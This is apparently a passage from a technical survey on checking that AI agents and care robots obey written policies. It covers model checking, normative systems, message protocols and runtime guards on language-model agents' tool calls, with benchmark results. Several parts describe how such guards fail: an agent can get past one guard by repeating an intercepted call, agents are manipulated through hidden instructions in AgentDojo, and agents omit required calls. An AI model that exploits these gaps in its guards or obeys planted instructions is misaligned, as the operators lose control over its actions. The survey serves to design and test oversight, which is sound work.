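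The revised rules produce much more agreement, but the first two are also less strict. A cake recipe arguably breaks the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly satisfies the revised one. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. nevertheless acknowledge that revisions can shift the meaning, and that consistent judgements may still depart from what the rule's author intended. A rule that told the agent to refuse every request would have an entropy close to zero but would be useless. Anyone who rewrites a policy in this way therefore has to validate the new text against the norms again.

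### Rules and open standards

Ambiguity is sometimes deliberate. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from open standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. He et al. write that legislators leave language open because people who disagree about details can still support a broad text, and because it can be applied to circumstances nobody foresaw. The duty of reasonable care that decided the claim against Air Canada is an open standard, and it applied to a chatbot without new legislation. A care robot may likewise be safer if it is told to call for help when a person seems to be in danger than if it is given a fixed list of symptoms.

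The argument against leaving agents such freedom is that open standards depend on institutions such as courts. Judges follow precedent and publish their reasons, higher courts correct them, and US courts can strike down laws too vague to guide conduct. He et al. argue that ambiguity is riskier for AI systems because they lack comparable safeguards. For example, the airline agent's decision about one customer sets no precedent for the next.

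Without such safeguards, irrelevant factors can influence the outcome. Borkakoty and colleagues found that agents told to be very helpful denied fewer returns than agents told to be direct, under the same policy. Extraverted and anxious customers also did slightly better than agreeable ones, although the correlations were tiny (0.11 at most). A company might be able to defend each refund and denial separately but not the overall pattern. Even if P₁ and P₂ both contain only acceptable runs, a norm of equal treatment can rule out switching between them.

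An open standard is easier to justify when a person reviews difficult cases. The airline's policy lets the agent transfer a customer to a human colleague, but the instruction to transfer requests that "cannot be handled" is one of the 17 loopholes, because an agent could transfer every customer who asks for something forbidden, or none of them. The airline would have to make this clause precise before it could safely leave other clauses open to interpretation.

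### Choosing a remedy

Rewriting the clause has the widest effect, because the new text applies to every later customer and the agent can read it. Rewriting also forces the airline to decide what it wants, but the policy's writers need to repeat their consistency checks after each change.

Settling single cases is quicker, and it can work if the decisions become precedents. The airline could add Rossi's case to the policy as a worked example to show the agent how the two clauses combine, without having to write a general rule for upgrades. Sierra's revisions fixed individual test tasks but gave the agent no such guidance, so a new task with a willing customer could raise the same question.

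Accepting several answers is the fairest approach when scoring agents, since an agent should not lose marks for a defensible reading. Cao recommends it where a policy is underspecified, along with separate scores for affected and unaffected tasks. Borkakoty and colleagues go further and score a decision by how well the policy supports it, not by whether it matches a single correct outcome. This requires a judge, and their human annotators agreed exactly on a five-point scale only 23 per cent of the time.

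An airline can accept several answers on matters such as how to word an apology, but it should apply one reading of the policy to certificates, because two passengers on the same delayed flight can compare what they received. The airline should choose the strict or the lenient reading and add a sentence to the policy stating which one applies.

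## Verification: proving that designed interactions respect a policy

Once the airline has settled on one reading of each clause, its engineers can check whether their design could break the policy. They need a model of the design that describes every step the system could take, and a version of the policy that is either true or false of each run. Verification then either proves that every run of the model satisfies the policy (D ⊆ P in the earlier notation) or produces a counterexample, a run that breaks it.

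*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) uses a common kind of model, a transition system M = (S, T, s₀, V). S is the set of states, T is the set of possible steps between them, s₀ is the starting state, and V specifies what is true in each state. Each path through the states is one possible behaviour of the system. Let Viol(M, n) be the set of paths that violate norm n. The design respects a policy when Viol(M, n) is empty for every norm n in the policy. A single violating path is enough to show that a design doesn't comply, but proving that it does means accounting for every path, and there are usually infinitely many.

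### A model with five states

Model checking solves this problem by searching states instead of paths. Suppose the airline replaces its language model with a conventional booking program, and the rule is that the program may change a booking only if the customer has agreed to that particular change.

| State | Program has described the latest request | Program has a yes on record | Possible next steps |
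|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | describe the change (to B) |
| B | yes | no | customer agrees (to C); customer asks for a different flight (to A) |
| C | yes | yes | change the booking (to E); customer asks for a different flight (to D) |
| D | no | yes | change the booking (to E) |
| E | booking changed | | next request (to A) |

State D exists because the engineers forgot to make the system erase a customer's earlier "yes" when she changes her mind. The rule forbids the step from D to E.

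The model checker starts at A and lists every state reachable in one step, then every state reachable from those, skipping any it has already seen. It finds the forbidden step and reports the path A, B, C, D, E. On this path, the program describes a nine o'clock flight and the customer agrees. She then asks about the noon flight, and the program books it because her earlier yes is still on record.

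To repair the design, the engineers change state C so that a new request leads back to A. The search now finds only states A, B, C and E. A customer can still change her mind any number of times, so there are infinitely many runs, but they all consist of the same few steps. None of those steps breaks the rule, so no run does. Testing alone could not have established this, because the engineers could try only finitely many conversations.

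### The robot that finished fetching the pasta

Engineers draw the care robot's design in RoboChart, a diagram language with support for time limits that is made for robot control software. RoboStar's *RoboTool* automatically translates the diagrams into mathematical definitions in tock-CSP. The translated rules use the same notation, so the model checker FDR can compare the design with the rules.

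Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design whose engineers had inadvertently made the robot finish its current task before it turned to an emergency. The tool checked the design against R3 and returned the counterexample below, in which each tock represents one minute.

| Minute | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mealtime arrives; the user is not occupied; the robot tells her about the meal |
| 1 | The robot is fetching ingredients; the user falls |
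| 2 and 3 | No new event |
| 4 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | No new event |
| 6 | The user assents; the robot calls emergency support |

The trace contains six tocks, one before the fall and five after it. R3 gives the robot four minutes to call if the person assents, so the call is a minute late. The robot obeys R1 because it tells the user about her meal at once, and R2 never applies because no smoke alarm sounds. The repaired rule R3′ shortens R3's ban on calls but keeps the four-minute deadline for someone who assents, so the call would still be late.

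The counterexample also helps engineers find the repair. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the ingredients and another two to make the call. If the engineers cannot shorten the second delay, the robot has to abandon its task within two minutes of a fall. A tester could easily miss the fault, since it shows up only if the user falls while the robot is busy and then agrees to a call. If she had refused, R3 would not have required a call, so the slow reaction would have broken no rule.

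### Facts a robot can learn in different ways

The standard method for checking a design against a specification requires every event in the design to be one that the specification allows at that point. This works badly for rules that depend on facts about the surroundings. If a care robot's rule applies when the room is hotter than 35°C, a standard check could treat reading a thermometer as a required step. But the robot may already have the temperature from the heating system, and Calinescu and colleagues point out that the rules are not meant to restrict how the robot gets this information.

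Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore changed the definition. A design conforms to a rule if, for every trace of the design, there is a trace that the rule allows and that matches it in two respects:

1. Both contain the same events at the same times, once the events that the rule does not mention have been left out.
2. At each of those events, the measures that the rule mentions have the same values in both.

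The robot can do other things in between, read additional measures, and read them in any order. In the pasta example, the comparison with R3 keeps the fall, the five tocks after it, the assent and the call, and R3 allows no trace that matches.

The researchers applied the method to their firefighting drone and to a dressing robot. The drone's design broke one of the two rules they checked, and the dressing robot's broke one of five. These failures show that designs can break rules in ways their engineers overlook, but the designs were small research models, so the failure rate is weak evidence about commercial products. The researchers checked only seven of the 25 rules that remained after the experts had removed conflicts and redundancies (nine for the drone and sixteen for the dressing robot). The other rules involved capabilities that the designs lacked, partly because the researchers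 had encouraged the experts to imagine new ones.

A counterexample can also reveal a bad rule. One of the drone's original rules forbade flying home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. In the counterexample, the battery becomes critically low one time step after the alarm, and the drone flies home, when obeying the rule could have meant crashing. The experts later limited the ban to times when the battery is charged, and the same design passed the check. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) therefore teaches design checking as one part of a process that also includes eliciting and validating the rules.

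### Agents whose insides are unknown

An airline can model everything that its customers' ticket-booking software could do, even though it cannot inspect that software to diagram how it decides. In this approach, a norm is a list of forbidden steps.

*Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) begins with a transition system K in which every step is labelled with the agent taking it. A normative system η is a set of forbidden steps. It must leave at least one permitted step in every state so that the system can always continue. Deleting the forbidden steps from K produces the system K † η. The designer's objective φ is a formula in a logic that can express "on every path" and "on some path". The norms are effective if φ is true in K † η.

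This calculation assumes that every agent obeys. Ågotnes and colleagues then ask whose obedience matters. In their example, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs, and take turns to act.

| Agent | Equipment it needs at the same time |
|---|---|
| a | printer and PC |
| b | printer and scanner |
| c | scanner and PC |
| d | scanner |

The norm requires an agent that holds all the equipment it needs to release it at its next turn. The objective is for every agent to keep getting all its equipment from time to time. Compliance by both a and b is necessary, because either could otherwise keep the only printer forever and the other would never print. It is not sufficient, because c and d could each keep a scanner, and b would wait forever. If either c or d also complies, one scanner stays in circulation and every agent gets a turn, so the groups {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are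 each sufficient.

The analysis assumes that all four agents already obey another norm, which stops them from taking equipment they don't need or two items of the same kind. If d could take both scanners, the group {a, b, c} would no longer be sufficient. So the analysis shows how much disobedience of one norm the system can tolerate, provided that something else, such as a locked cupboard, enforces the others.

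Formally, a group C is sufficient if φ holds when exactly the members of C comply and still holds when any others comply as well. The second condition is needed because additional compliance can defeat an objective. Suppose the objective is that a nurse can get a certain drug at night, and the only way is for a porter to break the rules by lending her his key. If the porter complies, the objective fails.

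Checking every larger group is slow, because 20 agents outside C already produce more than a million groups. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. However, if the objective concerns every path, as in "the program never changes a booking without a yes", checking C alone is enough, and the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the system. This works because obedience by more agents only removes paths, so it cannot introduce one that violates the objective. Most prohibitions have this form, so the hard case may matter less in practice than the theorem implies.

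Other results depend on how engineers describe the system. *On the Logic of Normative Systems* (2007) finds that the difficulty of model checking ranges from P-complete, which is solvable in polynomial time, to ExpTime-hard, which takes at least exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty depends partly on whether the description lists every state or uses a compact notation, in which thirty yes-or-no facts can describe about a billion states.

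Norms that change with circumstances, such as limits that tighten after a warning, add their own states. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) shows that a designer may need exponentially many of these extra states to achieve an objective. *Big, but not unruly* (2014) identifies an easier case in large systems where the outcome depends on how many agents choose each action, not on which agents choose it.

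### Protocols and commitments

A different approach specifies only the messages between agents, not the agents' possible actions. In Munindar Singh's Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL), introduced in 2011, a protocol specifies what information the sender of each message must already have and what information the message creates. A protocol for changing a flight could look like this.

| Message | Sender and receiver | Sender must already have | Message creates |
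|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | airline to customer | | offer number, change, price |
| Accept | customer to airline | offer number, change, price | decision, consent |
| Reject | customer to airline | offer number, change, price | decision |
| Update | airline to booking system | offer number, change, consent | confirmation |

For each offer number, an item of information can have only one value. Accept and Reject both create the decision, so the customer can send only one of them. Update requires consent to the same offer. If the customer asks about the noon flight after agreeing to the nine o'clock one, the airline has to make an offer with a new number, and the earlier consent does not apply to it. The protocol therefore prevents the fault in the five-state booking program, whatever software either side uses.

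Engineers can verify a protocol before they know who will take part. They check that it is safe, meaning no two messages can give the same item different values, and live, meaning an exchange can always finish.

Commitments specify what the messages mean for the people involved. For example, an airline might commit to issuing a ticket within an hour if the passenger pays by six o'clock. Payment makes the commitment unconditional, the ticket fulfils it, and the airline violates it if the hour passes without a ticket. Anyone who can see the messages can tell which of these has happened. The seminar report by De Vos and colleagues includes a talk by Matteo Baldoni and Cristina Baroglio on introducing commitments and information protocols into JaCaMo and Jason, tools for programming groups of agents.

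A protocol cannot make its participants honest, so the airline's agent could send Update with a consent it invented. The designers could prevent this by having the customer send her acceptance directly to the booking system, but no arrangement of messages can show that she understood the price.

### Two careful agents and one extra certificate

Verifying each agent separately is not enough. Suppose the airline's policy allows one certificate per passenger for a cancelled flight. A chat agent and a telephone agent can both issue certificates, and each first checks the passenger's file and issues one only if the file contains none. Engineers check each agent in a model where nobody else accesses the file, and both pass.

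Now a passenger complains by chat and by telephone at the same time.

1. The chat agent looks at the file and finds no certificate.
2. The telephone agent looks at the file and finds no certificate.
3. The chat agent issues a certificate.
4. The telephone agent issues a certificate.

Each agent has followed its rule, but the passenger has two certificates. If each agent checks the file before it issues a certificate, the two checks and two issues can occur in six orders. In two of these orders, one agent finishes before the other checks, so the second agent finds the certificate and stops. In the other four, both agents check before either issues a certificate, and the airline pays twice. A model checker would find this error if its model included both agents. The simplest repair is to have the database check the file and issue the certificate in a single step that no other agent can interrupt.

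The dressing robot's failure was similar. Its control software runs two parts in parallel, one that manages dressing and one that monitors for falls. After a fall, the second part must complete a call to human support within a minute if the user agrees. After an abandoned attempt at dressing, a rule gives the user two minutes to agree to another attempt, and no call may go through in that time. In the counterexample, the user falls, the robot starts a call, and then somebody abandons the dressing. The dressing rule now blocks the call for two minutes, so the robot can't complete it within the required minute.

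Getir Yaman and colleagues report that an expert chose to relax the one-minute deadline. This choice is questionable because it delays help after a fall to protect a second attempt at putting on a coat. Their table of rules also gives the rule on falls a one-minute deadline, so the relaxed design appears to break that rule instead. Making an exception to the dressing rule for users who have fallen seems better.

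In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) expects the problem to grow as buildings acquire agents from different vendors. He argues that rules for single systems do not yet address harms that emerge when several compliant agents share infrastructure. His paper is a research agenda and does not measure how often such harms occur.

### From the model to the home

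Even when engineers generate the control code automatically from the verified diagram, the proof does not cover everything the robot depends on, because the diagram refers to external operations. In the dressing robot's model, a single deadline covers everything from dialling to the completed support call, so the model contains no run in which the connection takes longer. The generated code can dial in time, but it cannot control how long the telephone network takes to connect the call.

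The model also includes assumptions about people. The rule language treats every measure as available immediately, so in the pasta example, finding out whether the user assents takes no time. A confused person on the floor might need half a minute to answer. A design that asks her at the last moment would pass the check but miss the deadline in her home. Engineers can add the delay to the model, but only if they anticipate it.

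Engineers may also have reason to leave possibilities out, because the number of states grows quickly. Every measure can change at every time step, and ten yes-or-no measures have 1,024 combinations. On a server with two terabytes of memory, checking the drone's two rules took 14 seconds and checking four of the dressing robot's rules took 863 seconds. These times are acceptable for a check run before deployment, but the models were small. Excluding some combinations speeds up the search, but if the engineers assumed that a fall and a smoke alarm never coincide, they would learn nothing about how the robot handles both.

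Assume-guarantee reasoning reduces the work by checking agents one at a time, with an explicit assumption about the others. The chat agent guarantees that it never issues a second certificate, assuming nobody else issues one between its check for an existing certificate and its issuing of a new one. The engineers then check whether the telephone agent satisfies that assumption and find that it doesn't, so they have found the fault without building the combined model. This saves a lot of work in larger systems, since ten agents with three stages each have 59,049 combinations of stages. The right assumptions are hard to find, and engineers also have to avoid circular arguments, in which each agent behaves well only because the other is assumed to. De Vos and colleagues treat what agents can assume about one another, and what the system guarantees them, as part of its architecture. In an open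 system, somebody must also hold outside agents to those assumptions.

Getir Yaman and colleagues mention theorem proving as another way to deal with the growing number of states. It derives the result by logical steps instead of visiting each state, and they expect much of the proof work could be automated for their rules.

Simulation can include details that a model checker could not handle, such as the layout of a kitchen. Calinescu and colleagues propose digital twins, which are detailed simulations of a particular robot and its surroundings, but say that more research is needed on how to link them formally to the rules. Simulation also covers only the runs that somebody tries. If a fault occurs in one run in 10,000, a thousand random runs have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A digital twin is also a model, so it can be inaccurate. Ghoroghi, who wants to use one to check agents'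 decisions before they take effect in a building, warns of calibration errors, sensor drift and structural mistakes.

Compliance with some norms may never be proved. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) says that verification needs precise, consistent and complete requirements, but that engineers find it very hard to write down what people consider obviously reasonable. It adds that existing languages cannot express some properties and that others may be undecidable, meaning that no procedure could settle every case.

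New agents are a further difficulty because they may not follow the design or even know about it. *A semantic framework for socially adaptive agents* proposes giving these agents the norms as explicit rules, which they try to adapt to. In a weak form of compliance, an agent may stop working to avoid a violation. That is reasonable for a customer's booking software, but a care robot that switches itself off may leave a fallen person without help.

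The airline could instead treat every newcomer as disobedient and check whether the agents it controls are a sufficient group in the sense of Ågotnes and colleagues. This is safer, but it works only if the model contains every step a newcomer could take. Suppose a new travel agent's software reserves seats and resells them, but the booking model has no step for resale. The engineers would have to add the step and repeat the proof, and they may not learn about the resales until passengers complain.

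## Verification of language-model agents: turning a written policy into enforced constraints

A model checker could prove the repaired booking program safe because engineers could list its states and every step between them. Nobody can make such a list for the language model behind the airline agent. The model's output is partly random, so it could produce almost any reply, including one that cancels an ineligible ticket. The claim that it never breaks the policy is therefore false if taken literally.

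A useful proof would have to show that violations are extremely unlikely whatever the customer writes. Existing proof methods for neural networks handle far smaller networks and properties with a precise numerical definition, which "the customer has agreed" lacks. Putting the policy in the agent's instructions doesn't help with the proof, because, as *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, agents may misinterpret or ignore it, and other people may manipulate them into violating it.

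Researchers therefore verify the layer around the model instead. The airline agent can change a booking only by calling a tool, so a guard between the agent and its tools can check each call before it takes effect. Adding such a guard to the benchmark is easy because every call passes through a single function. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a guard that overrides only that function.

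### From a sentence to a formula

Engineers first split the written policy into atomic conditions, each of which is true or false for a given call, and work out where a guard could find the facts to check each one. The airline's cancellation rule contains six conditions. A seventh comes from the general rule that the agent must get confirmation before it changes a booking.

| Symbol | Condition | Where the guard can look |
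|---|---|---|
| F | Someone has already flown part of the trip | flight records |
| H | The customer booked within the last 24 hours | booking record and clock |
| A | The airline cancelled the flight | flight records |
| B | The ticket is in business class | booking record |
| I | The customer has travel insurance | booking record |
| R | The insurance covers her reason for cancelling | conversation and insurance terms |
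| Y | She has said yes to this cancellation | conversation |

The agent may cancel a reservation if

¬F ∧ (H ∨ A ∨ B ∨ (I ∧ R)) ∧ Y,

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Suppose a customer booked an insured economy ticket 30 hours ago, has not flown, and wants to cancel because she has found a cheaper flight. She says yes, but her insurance does not cover that reason. H, A, B and R are all false, so the part in brackets is false and the guard blocks the call. If she were ill and her insurance covered illness, the guard would allow it. If she had already flown the first leg, F would be true, and the policy would require a transfer to a human colleague.

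Some rules also depend on what the agent did earlier. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, express the rule about flown flights as a formula over the record of tool calls:

∀c ∃c′ (c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true).

Here c stands for a call that cancels a reservation and c′ for a call that checks that nobody has flown. The formula requires every cancellation to follow a successful check on the same reservation. This is stricter than ¬F, because an agent that cancels without checking breaks the rule even if nobody has flown.

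### What a guard guarantees

If the formula is true, the guard lets the tool run. Otherwise it blocks the call and usually returns an error message, so that the agent can try something else, or it passes the decision to a person. Writing C for the formal constraint, the guarantee rests on three premises:

1. Every tool call passes through the guard.
2. The guard allows a call only if C is true according to the facts it has.
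3. Those facts are correct and do not change before the tool runs.

Every executed call therefore satisfies C. The argument does not depend on the language model, so it holds for any model, including one that a customer has tricked. The third premise can fail when several agents share a database, as when the chat and telephone agents each checked a passenger's file and then both issued a certificate.

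An agent can satisfy C and still break its policy. C may mistranslate the policy, and the guard may get a fact wrong if the only evidence for it is in the conversation. C also does not cover calls that the agent should have made but didn't, or what the agent tells the customer. Air Canada's loss came entirely from what its chatbot told a customer, so a guard on tool calls would not have prevented it.

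He, Desai and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks and report that every run conformed to the formal specifications, compared with at most 93 per cent under other methods. Full conformance is expected, because their monitor blocks any call that would violate a specification. The more informative result is that agents completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best alternative. Before making any calls, the agent writes a plan with branches for different circumstances, and the automated program verifier Dafny tries to prove that every path through the plan satisfies the specifications and that none gets stuck. If the monitor later blocks a call, the agent can return to the plan instead of guessing what to do next.

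### Facts that exist only in the conversation

The guard can check most of the cancellation rule against a database, but not R or Y. This problem is common. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts 43 requirements in the airline's policy, 29 of which depend on the conversation or on earlier look-ups. In a different flight-booking environment, *PROBE* (2026) uses fixed checks for 16 of 20 rules, while the other four, including explicit confirmation, need a judgement about meaning.

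A guard that sees only the proposed call cannot enforce a rule that the customer must confirm an action before the agent takes it. The call to cancel a reservation looks the same whether or not the customer has agreed, so the guard must either allow it in both cases or block it in both, and will be wrong in one of them. Kang and colleagues tested this with a language model as the guard. When they removed the conversation from the guard's input, the agent succeeded in none of 104 runs that required a change to a booking. With the conversation included, the agent succeeded in 26 per cent.

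A system can check for a customer's consent by searching their messages for phrases such as "yes" or "go ahead", but this may miss replies such as "that works for me". In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) instead use GPT-4o to extract the facts from the conversation and the proposed call, and the solver Z3 to check whether the call is consistent with the policy. Z3's reasoning is exact, but if GPT-4o records a yes that the customer never gave, Z3 will approve the call.

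The result also depends on what the solver is asked to check. Winston and colleagues use Z3 to check whether any values of the unknown facts would make the call permissible. If Z3 isn't told whether the customer has flown, the check can pass on the assumption that she hasn't. They reduce this risk by listing the facts that GPT-4o must supply for each tool. A stricter guard would block the call if any values would make it a violation, but it would also block more legitimate calls.

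*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a preprint from the company Corners, accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent's claim that a customer agreed does not establish that they did. Each agreement covers only one change, and the agent must ask again before making another.

The airline could avoid much of this difficulty by having the customer press a button labelled with the reservation and the action. Y would then be an entry in the database, and the guard would no longer have to interpret her words to determine it. R would still need interpretation, because customers describe their reasons in their own words.

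### Prohibitions and obligations

Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor limited to watching a program and stopping it cannot enforce every policy. Because the monitor observes only the run so far, it can correctly stop the run only if every possible continuation would break the policy. Otherwise, it might stop a run that would have complied. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be put right later. "Never cancel a ticket without a yes" is a safety property, and a guard can enforce it by blocking the cancellation.

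An obligation without a deadline is not a safety property, because the agent could always fulfil it later and the monitor can never detect a violation. A deadline makes the violation happen at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot prevent it by blocking actions. When the care robot has ten seconds left to report a smoke alarm, blocking its other actions will not cause it to make the telephone call.

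Blocking can enforce an obligation that is really a condition on a later action. For example, a guard can enforce "get a yes before changing the booking" by blocking any change made without one. But blocking does not ensure that the agent transfers a customer who has already flown part of her trip. A guard can block the cancellation, but the agent may then apologise and end the conversation without transferring her. Engineers could forbid the agent to end the conversation before the transfer, but it might keep talking until the customer gave up.

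In tests, agents often omit calls they are required to make. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates test tasks from procedural manuals, along with checks on which calls an agent must and must not make. It builds benchmarks and does not block calls itself. Six models failed 10,895 of its checks, and 76 per cent of these failures involved a missing call. A guard could have blocked later calls that depended on the missing ones, but it could not have made the agent make the missing calls.

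To ensure that an agent meets an obligation, a system must be able to prompt the agent, act in its place or call a person. *PolicyGuide* describes a system that prompts the agent. It turns the policy into a graph of steps, and before each reply a second language model finds the first unfinished step and tells the agent what to do. The largest gain was on the benchmark's telephone-company tasks, where 54 per cent of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with 4.7 per cent for the airline. The share of telephone tasks that GPT-5.4 completed in all four attempts rose from 19 to 61 per cent.

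However, an agent can ignore the prompts and break the policy by repeating an intercepted call. After each customer message, the system intercepts only the first change that the workflow does not yet authorise, then lets further attempts through until the customer writes again.

### Violations prevented and legitimate actions blocked

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a guard in ordinary Python code for each tool. The study tested these ToolGuards on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something that the policy forbids. The agent's success rate rose from 45 to 68.5 per cent, and the probability of succeeding in all ten of ten attempts rose from 23 to 50 per cent. The study left out the other 28 tasks, so it cannot show how often the guards blocked legitimate changes.

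Kang and colleagues ran ToolGuard and their own PolicyGuard on all 50 tasks. In PolicyGuard, a language model reads the whole conversation and the policy before it approves or blocks each change. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed in all four attempts, and also includes PolicyGuide, from the same three researchers.

| Guard | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks that require a refusal | 26 tasks that require a change |
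|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 75% | 19% |
| ToolGuard | 52% | 88% | 19% |
| PolicyGuard | 58% | 100% | 19% |
| PolicyGuide | 62% | 92% | 35% |

PolicyGuard was better at preventing forbidden changes, while PolicyGuide helped more with permitted ones. The gap on tasks that require a change was only four tasks, and the same people developed both systems and ran the comparison, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

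A crude guard can make a stronger agent perform worse. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ToolGuard lowered the share of tasks completed in all four attempts from 72 to 58 per cent, because success on tasks that required a change fell from 50 to 19 per cent. PolicyGuard raised the overall share to 78 per cent. Kang and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4 imply that ToolGuard blocked about 173 of 234 attempted changes, but only 12 of those blocks were in tasks that called for a refusal. PolicyGuard blocked about 109 of 247, with 14 of the blocks in such tasks. Some of the remaining blocks may have been correct, since an agent may attempt a permitted change before asking for confirmation.

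With Winston and colleagues' solver, invalid changes fell from about half of all changes to 29 per cent. The agent also made slightly fewer correct changes, and its overall success rate stayed almost the same. Winston and colleagues had corrected their translation of the policy by running it on the same benchmark, so it might do worse on new requests.

Yu and colleagues report the largest reduction in violations. Without their gate, 234 of 353 changes to airline bookings broke the clauses they checked, compared with 3 of 116 with it. The gate also refused 226 attempts, so the agent made far fewer changes. Its success rate on single attempts still rose from 39 to 48 per cent, though that could be due to chance. The 66 per cent violation rate without the gate falls to 37 per cent if one reads the confirmation rule as letting a single yes cover several changes announced together.

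The same approach interfered more with legitimate tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. One rule stopped the agent from sending anything to a recipient the user had not named. This blocked attacks, but also ordinary requests to look up a recipient in a document. The gate lowered success on legitimate tasks by up to 76 percentage points, depending on the type of work.

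Fixed rules run much faster than a second model. Yu and colleagues' gate takes microseconds to check an action, while their reimplementation of PolicyGuard lengthened the average simulation by 74 per cent. Blocking an action also lengthens the conversation, because the agent has to recover. On tasks that required a change, GPT-5.4's conversations averaged 19.3 turns without a guard. ToolGuard added 5.8 turns and PolicyGuard added 3.8.

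The systems also differ in what they can promise.

| System | What decides | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| SOTERIA (He, Desai and colleagues) | formal specifications checked against the record of calls | every executed call satisfies the specifications |
| NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | fixed rules applied to tool results and customers' messages | every executed call satisfies the rules, given those facts |
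| Solver-aided checking (Winston and colleagues) | a solver, using facts that a language model extracts | every executed call is consistent with the formal policy, given the extracted facts |
| ToolGuard (Zwerdling and colleagues) | generated code, checked by tests | every executed call has passed the code, which may itself be wrong |
| PolicyGuard (Kang and colleagues) | a language model's judgement | no formal guarantee |
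| PolicyGuide | a language model's judgement, given mostly as advice | no formal guarantee |

A formal guarantee does not make a system more accurate overall. PolicyGuard has none, but it can recognise a customer's agreement that a formal rule would miss. An airline could combine the two approaches by using fixed rules for conditions it can check in its database and a model's judgement for the rest, though the guarantee would then cover only the fixed rules.

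### Errors in the translation

Winston and colleagues tried four ways of translating the airline's policy into logic. A language model working alone produced code that often did not run. When they returned the error messages to the model, the code ran but left out many rules. An automated-reasoning tool from Amazon produced about 600 lines, which a language model rated as covering around 95 per cent of the policy.

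The third translation still allowed forbidden cancellations. It stated that a customer may cancel if she booked within the past 24 hours, but not that she is otherwise forbidden to cancel. In logic, an "if-then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the solver could treat a cancellation 30 hours after booking as permitted. People usually read "only if" into such a rule without noticing, but a formula has to include it. For the fourth version, the researchers changed the tool's instructions and corrected its output by hand.

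Other studies report error rates for individual steps. Zwerdling and colleagues had GPT-4o match passages of the airline's policy to tools, and it found 77 per cent of the relevant passages on average. GPT-4.1 then wrote guards that passed 75 per cent of 61 hand-written tests, or 82 per cent when people had done the matching. Yu and colleagues found structural faults in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the online shop. One shop rule would have stopped every conversation at the first step, because it blocked all tools, including those that authenticate customers, until the agent had authenticated the customer.

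Software can find this kind of fault by comparing each rule with the list of tools, but that comparison cannot reveal a rule with the wrong meaning. The telephone company's policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The translation turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old conversations and finding that the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

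Replaying conversations works well for finding rules that are too strict, but it will not reveal missing ones. In the online shop, 21 of the 40 violations that got past the gate involved two clauses for which the compiled policy had no rule. Yu and colleagues check for deadlocks one rule at a time, so two rules can pass even if each blocks the tool that the other needs. An analysis of the whole rule set, like the one Feng and colleagues ran on the care robot's rules, would be better suited to finding such conflicts.

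MANTRA uses a language model to translate the policy text twice, once into checks for a task and, separately, into a model of the procedure. The Z3 solver then searches for sequences of up to 16 tool calls that one translation accepts and the other rejects. Of 703 generated tasks, 285 passed this process and a final human review. Anand and colleagues found no accepted task in which both translations contained the same invented detail. They do not claim to certify compliance with the original document, because GPT-5.4 wrote both translations and could misread an ambiguous clause the same way twice.

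*interwhen* (2026) uses the proof language Lean to show that the code of a checker matches its formal specification. This rules out programming errors in the checker, but a language model wrote the specification too. No proof can show that the model read the policy correctly, because the policy's prose has no formal meaning to compare with the specification. He, Desai and colleagues therefore have people go through the policy clause by clause and check that each enforceable rule about changing data has a formal counterpart. This takes time but is needed only once for each version of the policy.

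### Machine-readable formats

Most of these projects use their own notation, so an airline that changes its guard may have to translate its policy again. A common format would avoid this and make it easier for auditors to compare versions. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a structured file that accompanies an agent. Each rule names an actor, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect (allow, deny or require escalation). The file also lists obligations, the evidence the agent must log and the policy's start and end dates.

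A validator checks that the file has all its required parts and that they fit together, for example that the policy does not expire before it takes effect. However, each condition is a plain string of text, and none of the checks that Mavračić describes tests what the conditions mean together. In his example of a bank's payment agent, one rule allows low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to existing payees, another escalates first payments of 1,000 or more, and a third denies payments to accounts flagged as belonging to money mules. A low-risk first payment of 500 falls under none of these rules. A small payment to an existing payee with a flagged account can fall under both the first rule, which allows it, and the third, which denies it. Other parts of the file may settle these cases, but the validator would not detect any that were left unsettled.

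The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), which the World Wide Web Consortium recommended as a standard in 2018, is a more general format. It was designed to state what people may do with digital content. An ODRL policy can contain permissions, prohibitions and duties, limited by constraints such as a date, and can specify whether permissions or prohibitions prevail when they conflict. But the standard explains largely in English how to evaluate a policy, and work on a formal semantics, which would define the result mathematically, is unfinished. Two guards could therefore reach different decisions from the same valid file, for instance about whether an agent may do something that no rule mentions.

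## Compliance: what it means and how it is measured in tests

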